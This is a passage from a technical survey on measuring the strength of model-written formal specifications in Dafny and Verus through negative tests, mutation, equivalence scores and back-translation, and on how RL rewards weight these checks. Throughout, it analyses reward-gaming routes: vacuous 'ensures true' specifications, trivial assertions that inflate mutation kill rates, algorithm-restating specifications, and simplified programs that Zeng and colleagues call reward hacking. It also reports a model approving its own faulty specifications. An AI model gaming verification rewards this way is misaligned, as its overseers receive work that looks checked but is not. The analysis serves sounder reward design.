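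With Claude Opus 4.5, this method raised the share of VERINA problems solved from 59.0% to 86.6%. When the model revised repeatedly using only its own judgement, it solved 72.2%. With tests but without the separate requirements, it solved 73.8%, while the score of the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 29.3% to 20.9%. The weaker model apparently needed feedback on which part of the description it had got wrong.

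In these runs, a language model also wrote the program that produced the tests' expected outputs. If that model misreads the description, the tests may contain the same error as the specification. VERINA's own hidden tests provide the independent check.

Ye, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on records of VeriSpecGen's runs on 6,842 problems instead of using reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-Coder-30B on the finished specifications alone raised its VERINA score only from 29.4% to 30.4%. Including the intermediate steps, such as splitting up the description and repairing clauses, raised it to 47.6%.

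Wang and colleagues compared VeriSpecGen and AuXSpec on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with no tests in the VERINA prompts. Training on VeriSpecGen's best data brought the model to 30.3%. AuXSpec's fine-tuning brought it to only 6.9%, but 120 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.2%. Most of AuXSpec's advantage therefore appears to come from the reward rather than from better examples.

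### Tests from real mistakes in Verus-SpecGym

In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test. If it can prove neither, the system compiles the specification into Rust and runs it. Verus could already compile simple specifications, and the researchers extended this to sets, maps and quantifiers over several variables. Postconditions in particular often had to be run.

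The tests come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that break them. If the site rejects a hack's input as invalid, that input becomes an invalid-input test. If the input is valid and the program answers it wrongly, that answer becomes a wrong-output test. The wrong outputs therefore come from real bugs in human-written programs that had already passed the official tests. Codeforces also has its own checker that decides whether an output is correct, so the benchmark can include problems with several acceptable answers.

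On average, each of the 581 problems has 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid inputs, 55 wrong outputs and 78 correct outputs. The model sees three examples of correct behaviour, and the rest stay hidden. A specification has to pass every test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but about a quarter of these also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output, which only the negative tests revealed.

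Model judges did less well on the same specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed a test, and it marked 49 (26%) as correct. A different model might be stricter, but the result is a reason not to rely only on a model's judgment of its own specifications.

GPT-5.3-Codex could solve most of the problems it failed to specify correctly. The researchers had its Python solutions to 187 problems that had a single correct answer per input and for which it had written a faulty specification, and 153 of those solutions were correct. Agarwal and colleagues used their tests only to evaluate models, but the tests could also serve as a training reward that the model cannot satisfy by copying its prompt. The main obstacle is that few programming tasks outside contests come with a public record of other people's wrong answers.

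## What can mutating the program or the specification reveal?

Contest sites supply wrong answers that people have actually given. For other tasks, a tool can manufacture faults by *mutation*: it makes a small change to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and then checks whether the changed program, called a mutant, still verifies against the original specification. A mutant that fails verification counts as killed, and one that passes counts as a survivor. The kill rate is

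killed / (killed + survivors)

which leaves out mutants that do not compile and those on which the verifier runs out of time. A tool can also keep the program and mutate the specification. The results mean different things:

| What changes | If the proof still passes | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The specification allows the change, which may or may not be a fault | The specification excludes the change, or the old proof no longer fits |
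| The specification becomes stronger | The original was weaker than it had to be | The program does not meet the stronger version, or the proof needs more help |
| The specification becomes weaker, for example by losing a clause | Nothing, since this is expected | Some method call relied on what was lost |

### Four mutants of Max

Suppose the specification of Max requires only that m be greater than or equal to every element of a non-empty array. A stronger specification also requires m to be one of the elements. The table shows which of four changed versions of the method each specification excludes.

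| Changed version | Output for [3,1,4,1,5] | Upper bound | Upper bound and membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first element | 3 | excludes | excludes |
| Returns the minimum | 1 | excludes | excludes |
| Returns the sum | 14 | allows | excludes |
| Compares with `>=` instead of `>` | 5 | allows | allows |

The last version behaves exactly like the original, because copying an element equal to m into m changes nothing. It is an *equivalent mutant*, and no specification that the original meets can exclude it. If verification failed only for the versions that a specification excludes, the kill rates would be 2/4 and 3/4, or 2/3 and 3/3 without the equivalent mutant.

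### Killed for the wrong reason

In practice Dafny also rejects the sum, even under the upper bound. A mutation tool changes the code and leaves the loop invariants as they were:

```
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < xs.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= m
  {
    m := m + xs[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

Every output of this program satisfies the upper bound, but the proof fails. Dafny checks the loop body for all values of i and m that the invariants allow, and when i is 0 they allow any m, including -5. Adding the first element, 3, to -5 gives -2, which is less than 3. One more invariant, `m >= 0`, repairs the proof. Without it, this program counts as killed, and the upper bound scores 3/4, the same as the stronger specification.

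A mutant can also fail verification for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. If the loop condition becomes `i <= xs.Length`, the method reads past the end of the array, which Dafny forbids even under `ensures true`. A vacuous specification can therefore have a fairly high kill rate.

This would be a serious problem in a reward, because the model writes the auxiliary annotations too. It could add an assertion after each assignment:

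```
  m := xs[i]; assert m == xs[i];
```

An assertion that a variable holds the value just assigned to it is trivial to prove, and it kills any mutant that assigns a different value on that line. A model could raise its kill rate by adding such assertions without changing the postcondition.

The remedy is to run each mutant on some inputs, keep the outputs that differ from the original program's, and evaluate the specification on those input-output pairs. The sum mutant returns 14 for [3,1,4,1,5], which the upper-bound specification accepts whatever the invariants are. The `>=` mutant never returns a different output, so it is excluded. The scores are then 2/3 and 3/3, as they should be. These pairs are negative tests like those in SpecRL, except that the wrong outputs come from faulty programs instead of a language model's suggestions.

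Running mutants requires inputs that expose the fault, an executable specification, and a time limit for mutants that never stop. The input [7], for example, exposes no fault because all four versions return 7. This approach still assumes that any output different from the original's is wrong.

### What MutDafny found

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied program mutation to 794 Dafny files, most from a public benchmark and some from an Amazon encryption library and a verified Ethereum virtual machine. It used 40 mutation operators, which are rules for changing code. Thirty came from tools for other languages. The other ten, such as using the wrong variable or swapping two neighbouring statements, were based on past bug fixes in Dafny projects.

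The tool produced 118,458 mutants, and the average kill rate per file was 82%. Amaral and colleagues conclude that Dafny specifications are good at detecting mutants. But they count invariants as part of the specification and count every failed proof as a kill, so the 82% figure probably overstates how much the preconditions and postconditions rule out.

Of the 30,459 survivors, 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition. Checking them all by hand was not feasible, so the researchers took 24 files at random and examined the 284 survivors in them, which took one person eight hours:

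| Verdict | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Undecided | 50 |

The 77 came from five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. One specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value. Three others always accepted an empty result, the same fault described earlier for the elements that two arrays share. Other researchers had already reported three of the five.

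The number of surviving mutants is also only a rough guide to how severe a fault is. Two specifications were for nearly the same task, collecting the elements that two arrays have in common, and had the same weakness. Eleven surviving mutants exposed it in one file and two in the other.

### Running the survivors

Silva and colleagues automated most of the manual checking. Their tool, DafnyCert, takes the mutants that verify, generates up to about 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, and looks for one on which the mutant and the original program return different outputs. Since both programs verify, such an input shows that the specification accepts two different outputs for it. DafnyCert found one for 3,055 of the 3,323 specifications that turned out to be weak (92%). In one example, a method counts the rungs to add to a ladder, and its postcondition requires only that the result is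 not negative. The original returns 462 for one input, but a mutant that always returns 0 also verifies.

This takes care of equivalent mutants but not of the invariant problem, because DafnyCert never runs a mutant whose proof has failed.

The study also shows that the raw kill rate is a poor guide to a specification's strength in difficult cases. For 324 methods, DafnyCert had a kill rate but had found neither a proof of strength nor a differing output. Later work established that 72 of these specifications were strong and 252 were weak. Equivalent mutants had kept 61 of the strong ones below a 100% kill rate, while 21 of the weak ones had reached 100%. Treating any surviving mutant as a sign of weakness was barely better than chance (a correlation of 0.10 with the true labels). A cut-off of 83% would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but finding that cut-off required knowing the true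 labels.

One mutation operator replaces the whole body of a method with default outputs, such as 0 or an empty list. On a sample of 491 methods, it exposed 69% of the weak specifications with 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of operators would generate. It also avoids the invariant problem, since the new body has no loop. However, many of the specifications it exposed were very weak. It would not expose the upper bound on Max, for instance, because that bound rules out a method that always returns 0.

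The search left 340 methods open. The researchers settled four by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which settled them all by writing either a proof of strength or a rival program that verifies, at about $0.27 per method. An agent can write suitable invariants along with a rival program, so this is another way around the problem. It would be expensive during training, though, since 100,000 attempts at that price would cost about $27,000.

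### Mutating the specification

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *IronSpec* and mutated only the specification. They chose this because specifications are shorter than programs and so have fewer mutants, and because a tool can often prove that one specification is weaker than another, which lets it discard uninformative mutants automatically.

IronSpec has nine mutation operators, which, for example, replace comparisons, logical connectives and variable names, or negate expressions. When it mutates a postcondition, it first discards any version that the original implies, because the verified program must satisfy that version too. It then discards versions that make the specification vacuous and reruns the whole proof on the rest. When it mutates a precondition, it instead discards any version that implies the original, and looks for versions that accept more inputs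 and still verify.

Widening Max's precondition from `xs.Length > 0` to `xs.Length >= 0` leaves the proof intact, which shows that the method also handles the empty array. Mutating the program would not show this, because each mutant's proof also assumes a non-empty array. Tightening the postcondition from `xs[j] <= m` to `xs[j] < m` makes the proof fail, since the maximum equals one of the elements. Such small edits can tighten an existing clause, but they are unlikely to produce the missing clause that `m` is in the array.

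Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications: six of their own with planted faults, two faulty examples from earlier work, and six from real verified systems. Mutation produced 61 survivors after the tool dropped those implied by a stronger survivor. The researchers judged 13 of them (21%) to be false alarms, meaning that the looser specification was intended. The eight specifications with known faults produced 36 of the survivors and none of the false alarms. In the real systems, 13 of 25 survivors were false alarms, or about half, which is close to the share of equivalent mutants in the MutDafny sample. Eleven of the 13 concerned the model of an attacker in a blockchain protocol. Tightening a clause there only restricts what the attacker can do, and a system that is safe against a strong attacker is also safe against a weaker one.

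IronSpec as a whole found ten faults in the six real systems, but mutation was what first pointed to a fault in only two of those systems. In one, a verified file server, the specification would have allowed an implementation that always returns an error. A much simpler check led to five of the ten faults. It scans each specification's text for inputs or outputs that the postconditions never mention, or mention only in part. In Amazon's encryption library, for example, the specification would have let the encryption method return a single zero byte for any message. This check needs no verifier, so it would take little compute in training, but a model could satisfy it with a clause that is always true, such as `m == m`.

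Missing invariants also distort the results of specification mutation. To repair the shared-elements specification, Amaral and colleagues changed a one-way implication (`==>`) to an equivalence (`<==>`) and also had to add an invariant. If a tool had changed only the arrow, the proof would have failed, and the tool would have wrongly reported that the program did not meet the stronger specification. In IronSpec's tests, one planted fault produced no surviving mutants when the program was correct, which Goldweber and colleagues attribute to the program's loop invariants.

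Both kinds of mutation can make a weak specification look strong, which is a bad kind of error for a reward. Specification mutation is most likely to do so when the model has omitted the hard part of the proof. A model that drops a clause usually also drops the invariant that supports it, so the proof fails when a tool puts the clause back, and the weak specification looks strong.

### Could a kill rate serve as a reward?

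No published training run appears to reward specifications for their kill rate or to select training data by it. Lahiri describes one of the nearest cases, a system for Verus that filtered model-written specifications before training on them. It tested the specifications on concrete inputs and outputs rather than on mutated programs.

Two other projects reward *tests* for killing mutants. *MIST-RL* (2026) trains a model to write test suites and, to save time, runs each new test only against mutants that earlier tests have not killed. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trains a model to fix software bugs and write a test for each fix. Its worked example uses eight variants of the fix that behave differently, and a shallow test that catches at most one of them gets almost no reward. Removing this part of the reward lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 4.9 points. These results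 suggest that mutation can be a useful training signal. But a test kills a mutant by running it, so neither project has to deal with broken proofs.

Computing time is one obstacle to scoring specifications with mutants. MutDafny generated about 150 mutants per file and took 22 minutes on average to process a file. Each attempt in a training run has its own specification, so the verifier would have to check the mutants again for every attempt. In SpecRL, Huang and colleagues spent 48% of each training step on scoring, and roughly half of that went to verification, with only one proof per attempt. If every attempt needed ten more proofs of similar length, a step would take about three and a half times as long.

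When the code is fixed, equivalent mutants survive for every attempt in the group. This scales all the kill rates down by the same factor, which the group-relative advantage largely cancels out. Noise from broken proofs does not cancel, because it depends on the annotations, which can differ between attempts. Two attempts with identical specifications could therefore receive different rewards, and training would favour the one whose proof breaks more easily.

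Running the mutants once, before training, and storing their wrong outputs as negative tests would be cleaner and take less computation. Scoring an attempt would then need no extra proofs. Filtering training data is also practical, because it happens only once. DafnyCert used 58 hours of processing time for 3,910 methods, so 20,000 similar methods would take about 300 hours, or roughly a day on the 12 parallel processes that Silva and colleagues used. But discarding every weak specification would have left them with only 15% of their data, so it might be better to use the surviving mutants to repair those specifications.

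In the joint task, the mutants come from the model's own program, so faulty code would make this reward unreliable, just as it does with negative tests. Suppose Max stops one element early because its loop condition is `i < xs.Length - 1`. One natural mutation removes the `- 1`, which corrects the program, and the model would earn credit for a specification that rejects it.

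## Can the code be used to check that its specification is strong enough?

A verifier can try to prove that the specification admits only the output the code returns, instead of searching for a faulty mutant that the specification admits. This requires no mutants, test cases or reference specification, which makes it attractive for the joint task, where a new request comes with none of them.

Zeng and colleagues built VeriEquivBench around this idea. For a program to get their *equivalence score*, Dafny must prove, as usual, that the code meets its specification. It must also prove that, for every input the precondition allows, the postcondition accepts only the code's output.

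### A script for the larger of two integers

Their example is a method that returns the larger of two integers, a and b, with this postcondition:

```
  ensures max >= a
```

The code meets this, so the usual proof passes. For the other proof, a tool generates a short script:

```
method Check_Max_Spec(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int)
{
  max := *;                 // any integer
  assume max >= a;          // that the postcondition accepts
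  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == max;
}
```

The script verifies only if the assertion holds for every choice of a, b and max. With a = 3 and b = 5, Max returns 5, but max could be 3 or 100, since both are at least 3. The assertion fails, so the program does not earn the score.

Adding `max >= b` would not be enough, because the postcondition would still accept 6. It must also require `max == a || max == b`. With all three conditions, it accepts only 5, and the assertion holds for all integers.

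The script calls Max, but Dafny uses only Max's specification, so it can establish only that `value` and `max` are each at least `a`. As Silva and colleagues point out, such a proof shows only that the specification allows at most one output per input. The code matters only in the usual proof that its output is allowed, which means the code must return the right output if only one is allowed.

### Narrow preconditions and failed proofs

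The script covers only the inputs that the precondition allows, so a specification can earn the score by allowing very few. For the Max method on arrays, this one passes both proofs:

```
  requires xs.Length == 1
  ensures m == xs[0]
```

A contradictory precondition passes too, because Dafny can prove any assertion from a contradiction. Silva and colleagues guard against this by adding `assert false` to the end of their version of the script and rejecting the specification if Dafny proves it. This check does not catch a precondition that is narrow but not contradictory. A reward based on the equivalence score would therefore need a separate term for the precondition, such as negative tests on inputs that the code handles.

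The proof can fail even when the specification is strong. Silva and colleagues ran the VeriEquivBench check on their 3,910 methods, and it confirmed only 453 of the 587 strong specifications (77%). Some failures came from how the script is written. For example, one method returns an array of the squares of the input elements, and its specification determines every element of the result. The script starts from an arbitrary result array, and Dafny cannot determine whether that array existed before the call. If it did, the call could have changed it, so Dafny discards the assumptions about its contents.

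Silva and colleagues avoid this by calling the method twice on the same input and asserting that the two results agree. This check confirmed 515 of the strong specifications (88%). The other 72 needed extra proof steps, usually including a lemma proved by induction.

The check is fast enough for training. The original version took 2.1 hours of processing time to check all 3,910 methods, or about two seconds each.

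### What the score found in older datasets

Zeng and colleagues applied the score to three existing collections of verified Dafny programs:

| Dataset | Programs that earned the score |
|---|---|
| DafnySynthesis | 76.22% |
| CloverBench | 61.29% |
| DafnyBench | 43.09% |

DafnyBench has the lowest figure, but it was not designed to have complete specifications. The DafnySynthesis figure is close to the 77% that Silva and colleagues later found, using certificates to show that 167 of 218 methods from that dataset had strong specifications. The CloverBench figure is harder to interpret. Its specifications were written by hand and each was required to determine a unique output, so some of the failures may be strong specifications that the script could not confirm.

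Inspecting the failures in DafnySynthesis also revealed a bug. One method should return the last position of an element in a sorted array, or -1 if the element is absent. Its loop never checked the final element, so it returned -1 when searching for 2 in [1,2]. The program still verified because its postcondition accepted -1 for every array. Zeng and colleagues repaired both the postcondition and the loop.

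VeriEquivBench itself contains weak specifications. Zeng and colleagues provide one specification labelled "strong" and one labelled "weak" for each problem. Silva and colleagues examined the files that contain a single method and found that 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" (70%) were weak. The labels record which stage of the pipeline produced a specification, and nobody had checked whether the "strong" ones were strong.

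### What 2025 models achieved

Zeng and colleagues also used the score to test models on the joint task. Each model got a problem description and four attempts to write a Dafny program with its specification and auxiliary annotations. On CloverBench's textbook problems, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 75.81% of the time. The researchers then had Claude invent 300 harder problems from random combinations of topics, data structures and algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote syntactically correct Dafny for 73.79% of these but solved none.

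GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score on the new problems, at 2.65%, or about eight problems. Even the programs that passed often solved a simplified version of the problem instead of the one described. Zeng and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they tested the models without training them on the score. Simplified programs could be common among the few that pass because a simple program is easier to specify exactly and to prove. If so, training on the score would make them more common.

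These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models would probably do much better. Nobody appears to have published equivalence scores for 2026 models on the same problems, but in the audit of CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the joint task on most of a different set of problems, written in Lean. Newer models can still write weak specifications. Agarwal and colleagues describe a contest problem in which paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6.

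By the end of Zeng and colleagues' training run on existing code, described earlier, 54% of specifications passed the comparison with a weak reference, but almost none earned the equivalence score. The comparison results kept improving, so the model was learning, but the reward did not favor specifications stronger than the reference.

Replacing the comparison with the equivalence score would probably not have worked from the same starting point, because almost no attempt would have earned the reward. The model might first need training with a graded reward, such as SpecRL's, until some attempts succeed.

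### When code and specification are wrong together

One of the failures that Zeng and colleagues analyse concerns a chess tournament. The problem is to count the ways of arranging players in a knockout bracket. The model's program instead counted the ways the games could turn out. With n players there are n - 1 games, each with two possible results, so it returned 2 to the power n - 1. The specification made the same mistake:

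```
  ensures count == exponential(2, |players|-1)
```

This specification determines the output exactly, and the code meets it, so the program receives the equivalence score. The program also passed 85% of the unit tests, because a model wrote those too.

The equivalence score cannot detect this kind of error, since neither proof uses the description. In the joint task, the score does not favour a program that does what the user asked over a simpler program with an equally exact specification. Comparison with a trusted reference would catch the tournament error, but the equivalence score is meant for problems that have no such reference.

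### When the specification restates the algorithm

The tournament specification also illustrates a *restated algorithm*, a specification that computes the answer instead of stating a condition on it. Some papers call this "tautological". For Max on arrays, it might look like this:

```
function MaxOf(xs: seq<nat>): int
{
  if |xs| == 0 then -1
  else
    var rest := MaxOf(xs[..|xs|-1]);
    if xs[|xs|-1] > rest then xs[|xs|-1] else rest
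}

method Max(xs: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m == MaxOf(xs[..])
```

The function `MaxOf` goes through the array just as the loop does. A specification that uses it earns the equivalence score easily, because a function has only one value for each input. If `value` and `max` both equal `MaxOf(xs[..])`, they equal each other, and Dafny doesn't need to reason about what the function computes. A specification built from `forall` and `exists` may be just as strong but need an inductive lemma to pass, so training a model on the score could favor specifications that restate the algorithm.

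This specification happens to be right. But if the loop had the earlier bug and stopped one element early, a function that copied it would also skip the last element, and both proofs would still pass. A separate condition, such as "m is at least every element", would expose the bug. A specification that copies the code's steps tends to copy its mistakes too, and a person checking it has to read the same algorithm twice.

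To prevent this, Wang and colleagues forbid the model that plans their postconditions from putting the result alone on the left of an equation whose right-hand side computes it. To test a postcondition, the model judges whether it could still recognise a correct result if the right-hand side were hidden. `m == MaxOf(xs[..])` fails because hiding `MaxOf(xs[..])` leaves nothing useful. The three-clause specification of Max passes because it describes the largest element by its relation to the others.

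The rule is a little too strict as a general definition of a bad specification. The sum of a list is most naturally defined by a recursive function, and a slow, obvious computation can be an excellent specification for a fast, complicated program. The specification becomes a problem when it follows the same steps as the code. Zeng and colleagues banned recursive definitions when Claude wrote specifications for the benchmark, but did not ban them in the prompt for the models they tested.

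### When several answers are correct

The equivalence score also penalises some specifications that are exactly what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for any position of a key in a sorted array, or -1 if it is absent:

```
  ensures index == -1 ==> key !in a[..]
  ensures index != -1 ==> 0 <= index < a.Length && a[index] == key
```

For the array [2,5,5,7] and the key 5, this specification accepts both 1 and 2, as it should. The script fails because 1 and 2 are not equal.

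A model trained on the score would have to specify which position the code returns. If the code scans from the left, the specification can require the first matching position. But an ordinary binary search returns whichever match its midpoint lands on first. The only practical way to specify that position is to repeat the search in the specification, so the score would push the model towards restating the algorithm. In the joint task, the model could instead rewrite the code to return the first match in the list. The code would still be correct, but the specification would include a requirement that the user never made.

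Zeng and colleagues' repairs to DafnySynthesis show the same pressure. One method reports whether an array contains an odd number and, if so, where the first one is. The original specification did not restrict the position when there was no odd number. The repaired specification requires it to equal the array's length, because the code happens to leave that value in the variable. The added requirement earns the score, but a caller has no obvious use for it.

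Other specifications are loose in one way that is harmless and another that is a real fault. For a method that finds the even numbers in an array, one specification requires every element of the result to be an even number from the array, and every even number in the array to appear in the result. It allows any order, which a user might accept. But it also allows any number of repeats, so it accepts [2,2,2] for the array [2]. The script fails on either kind of looseness and doesn't show which one caused the failure.

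*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses a more careful definition, in which each input has a *set* of intended outputs and the postcondition must reject everything outside it. This can be checked by searching for a second output that the specification accepts, but only when the set has one member. The paper uses that search in practice, on the grounds that typical LeetCode problems have one intended answer.

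When a problem has several correct outputs, a script could replace `==` with a looser comparison, such as "the same elements in any order". But someone would have to choose the comparison for each problem, and a model that made this choice could pick one loose enough to hide a weak specification.

### Clover's six checks

Since the two proofs don't involve the description, Zeng and colleagues add a separate step that does. This step derives from *Clover*, an earlier system by Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), who also created CloverBench. Clover takes the code, the specification and a description in ordinary language, and checks each pair in both directions. One of the six checks is the usual Dafny proof. In each of the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three texts from one of the others, and the system compares the reconstruction with the original.

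The comparison method depends on the kind of text. Dafny tries to prove two specifications equivalent, two programs are compared on five test inputs, and GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing. A program passes only if all six checks succeed.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs and 240 incorrect variants, all of which verify in Dafny. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%) when each check had one try, and 52 (87%) when each had ten. It rejected every incorrect variant in both settings. The table shows how many of 60 cases each check rejected with ten tries. It omits variants in which only the description was wrong.

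| Check | Correct programs | Specification weakened | Specification and description weakened together | Code and specification changed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification (Dafny) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New code from the specification | 3 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| New description from the specification | 0 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| New specification from the description | 7 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| New code from the description | 4 | 4 | 18 | 55 |
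| New description from the code | 0 | 0 | 43 | 40 |

Most of the detections came from writing a new specification from the description, which caught every weakened specification and every case in which the code and specification were both wrong. In effect, the model writes its own reference specification, and Dafny compares the two specifications.

Testing a specification's strength by having GPT-4 write new code from it caught only 16 of the 60 weakened specifications, probably because GPT-4 guessed what was intended. If a specification requires only an upper bound on the elements of an array, GPT-4 may well write a program that returns the maximum, even though any larger number would also satisfy the specification. A more capable model could make this check worse by guessing the intent more often.

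Clover could handle 33 of the 50 programs in an outside dataset. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong. The programs in both tests were short, and Clover requires every description to determine a unique output, so it would also struggle with a description that allows "any matching position".

In training, the bigger concern is that two readings of the description may share the same misunderstanding. Clover catches the tournament error only if the second reading is correct. If the model being trained also does the reconstruction, it may repeat its own mistake, and rewarding agreement would favour readings it can reproduce reliably, right or wrong.

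### Translating the specification back into prose

Zeng and colleagues use only one of Clover's reconstructions when they score models. One model turns the specification back into a description in ordinary language, and a second model compares that description with the original request. They intend the user to make this comparison eventually.

To discourage guessing, their prompt has the translator first come up with a minimal program that would satisfy the specification, then describe the problem that program solves. One request was to check whether a recorded route through a museum used only connected rooms and visited certain checkpoints in order. Claude's specification was so loose that the translation described a method that approves every route, so even someone who cannot read Dafny could see the weakness.

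Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 82.98% of Grok-4's translations matched the original description. The specifications in that test had already been filtered for quality, so the result mainly measures how often the method accepts good ones. The examples also raise doubts about the judge. It gave the tournament translation a reasonable score of 5 out of 100, but the printed explanation is about a ski resort's revenues.

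*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 362 pairs of a description and a Dafny specification, based on CloverBench. In 182 pairs, the specification did not match the description, although the programs all verified. The other 180 specifications were faithful, and 118 of those were rewrites that Dafny had proved equivalent to the original. Without the rewrites, a judge could score well just by noticing which specifications looked altered.

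Claude Haiku 4.5 translated each specification without seeing the request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the translation against the request. The table compares this method with asking Sonnet directly whether the specification matches the request.

| Method | Faithful pairs accepted | Wrong pairs caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | about 80% | about 88% | 84.0% |
| Direct question, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 85.6% | 92.3% | 88.9% |
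| Translation, then comparison, with the same list | 91.7% | 94.5% | 93.1% |

The translation method therefore missed about 10 of the 182 wrong pairs and rejected about 15 of the 180 faithful ones. This is far better than the same check in Clover, which caught 40% to 70% of each kind of wrong variant in one try, though the newer test also used newer models.

The average fell to 90.1% when the translator could see the user's request, because the translations moved closer to what the user had asked for, which hid the discrepancy. The same happened in the other three formal languages that Amster and colleagues tested.

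Translation made little difference with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% with the list alone and 95.3% with a translation added. Translation therefore seems most useful when the judge is weak, or when the final decision is made by a person who cannot read the formal language.

Earlier evidence was less favourable to translating back. Amster and colleagues cite *Mathesis*, which compared the two approaches on mathematical statements that a model had translated into Lean. Translating back scored 0.65 and asking directly scored 0.85 on F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed errors. The two studies' results may differ because *Mathesis* used mistakes a model had made, whereas most of the errors in *claimcheck* came from deliberate edits to correct texts. Trained models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot than planted ones, particularly if their reward depends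 on the judge's approval.

A formal tool can replace the judge, but only if it compares the right texts. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate Texas statutes into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed.

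The two versions can agree even if the first translation was wrong. Suppose a model turns "return the largest element" into a Dafny specification that only requires Max to return an upper bound. An accurate translation back into English would be "return a number at least as large as every element", and translating that into Dafny would give the upper bound again. The solver would find the two specifications equivalent, although both are too weak. Clover avoids this by writing its second specification from the original description.

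## How do weights and gates in the reward change what trained models write?

Most of these rewards combine several checks, such as whether an answer compiles, verifies and rejects wrong outputs. Their designers choose the weight of each check and which checks act as *gates*, which an answer must pass before later terms count. SpecRL, AuXSpec and Re:Form differ in these choices, and some of the differences are visible in what their models wrote.

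### What SpecRL pays for

In SpecRL, the model writes a specification for existing code. Huang and colleagues add up four terms:

| Stage | What the answer must do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | contain a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| Compilation | compile | 0.15 |
| Verification | pass the verifier | 0.30 |
| Tests | reject the negative tests | 0.50 × rejection rate |

An answer that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones. A verified specification therefore scores at least 0.50 (unless one of the safeguards below applies), while an unverified one scores at most 0.20, however strong it is.

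The weights determine how much reward a stronger specification earns relative to one that is easier to prove. In the earlier example, a model has an independent 80% chance of proving each of the three clauses for Max. The table shows the average reward for each choice, assuming that every answer compiles and that SpecRL scores it on the same four negative tests as before.

| Clauses kept | Chance of a proof | Rejection rate | Average reward |
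|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound | 80% | 1/4 | 0.54 |
| Upper bound and membership | 64% | 3/4 | 0.63 |
| All three | 51% | 4/4 | 0.61 |

If only verification counted, the empty specification would do best. With SpecRL's weights, the best choice is a two-clause specification that omits the rule for an empty array. The full specification does better only when the chance of proving each clause exceeds about 84%. If verification remained a gate but added no reward itself, that threshold would be 75%. So moving weight from verification to the tests should make strong specifications worthwhile for models that are worse at proofs. Huang and colleagues took their weights from Re:Form and kept them fixed, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

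### Why a vacuous specification earns nothing

SpecRL gives vacuous text a score of zero because partial credit would otherwise let `ensures true` outscore a serious attempt whose proof fails. The earlier group of four attempts at Max illustrates how this changes training if a plain `ensures true` replaces the disguised vacuous specification.

The safeguard lowers the group's mean reward from 0.55 to 0.425 and raises the standard deviation from 0.243 to 0.344. This raises the advantage of the honest failure, whose proof lacks an invariant, from −1.44 to (0.20 − 0.425) / 0.344 = −0.65.

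| Attempt | Reward without safeguard | Advantage | Reward with safeguard | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification, failed proof | 0.20 | −1.44 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| `ensures true` | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0 | −1.23 |
| Upper bound | 0.625 | +0.31 | 0.625 | +0.58 |
| Upper bound and membership | 0.875 | +1.34 | 0.875 | +1.31 |

The honest failure now ranks above the vacuous specification, although training still discourages both.

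The safeguard makes a bigger difference when no serious attempt verifies. If three serious attempts fail and a fourth uses `ensures true`, then without the safeguard the vacuous specification would have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Setting its reward to zero reverses the sign of all four advantages. Huang and colleagues feared that in this situation a model would settle on vacuous specifications and need many updates to rediscover useful ones.

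The 0.20 is not a reward for honesty, of course. Any specification that compiles earns it, including a false one.

SpecRL's rule against `assume` also gives zero reward to any answer that changes the original program. Otherwise the model could replace the program with one that is easier to verify. The joint task has no original program to preserve, so this part of the rule has no direct equivalent there.

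### Removing the tests or the gate

Huang and colleagues tested two parts of the reward by removing them and retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They chose this size because the smallest model was often too weak to show stable effects and the larger ones took much more compute to train. The table gives single-attempt results on the 232 DafnyComp programs.

| Reward used in training | Verified | Rejection rate |
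|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| All four terms | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the tests | below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without the verification term and gate | below 1.72% | 29.42% |

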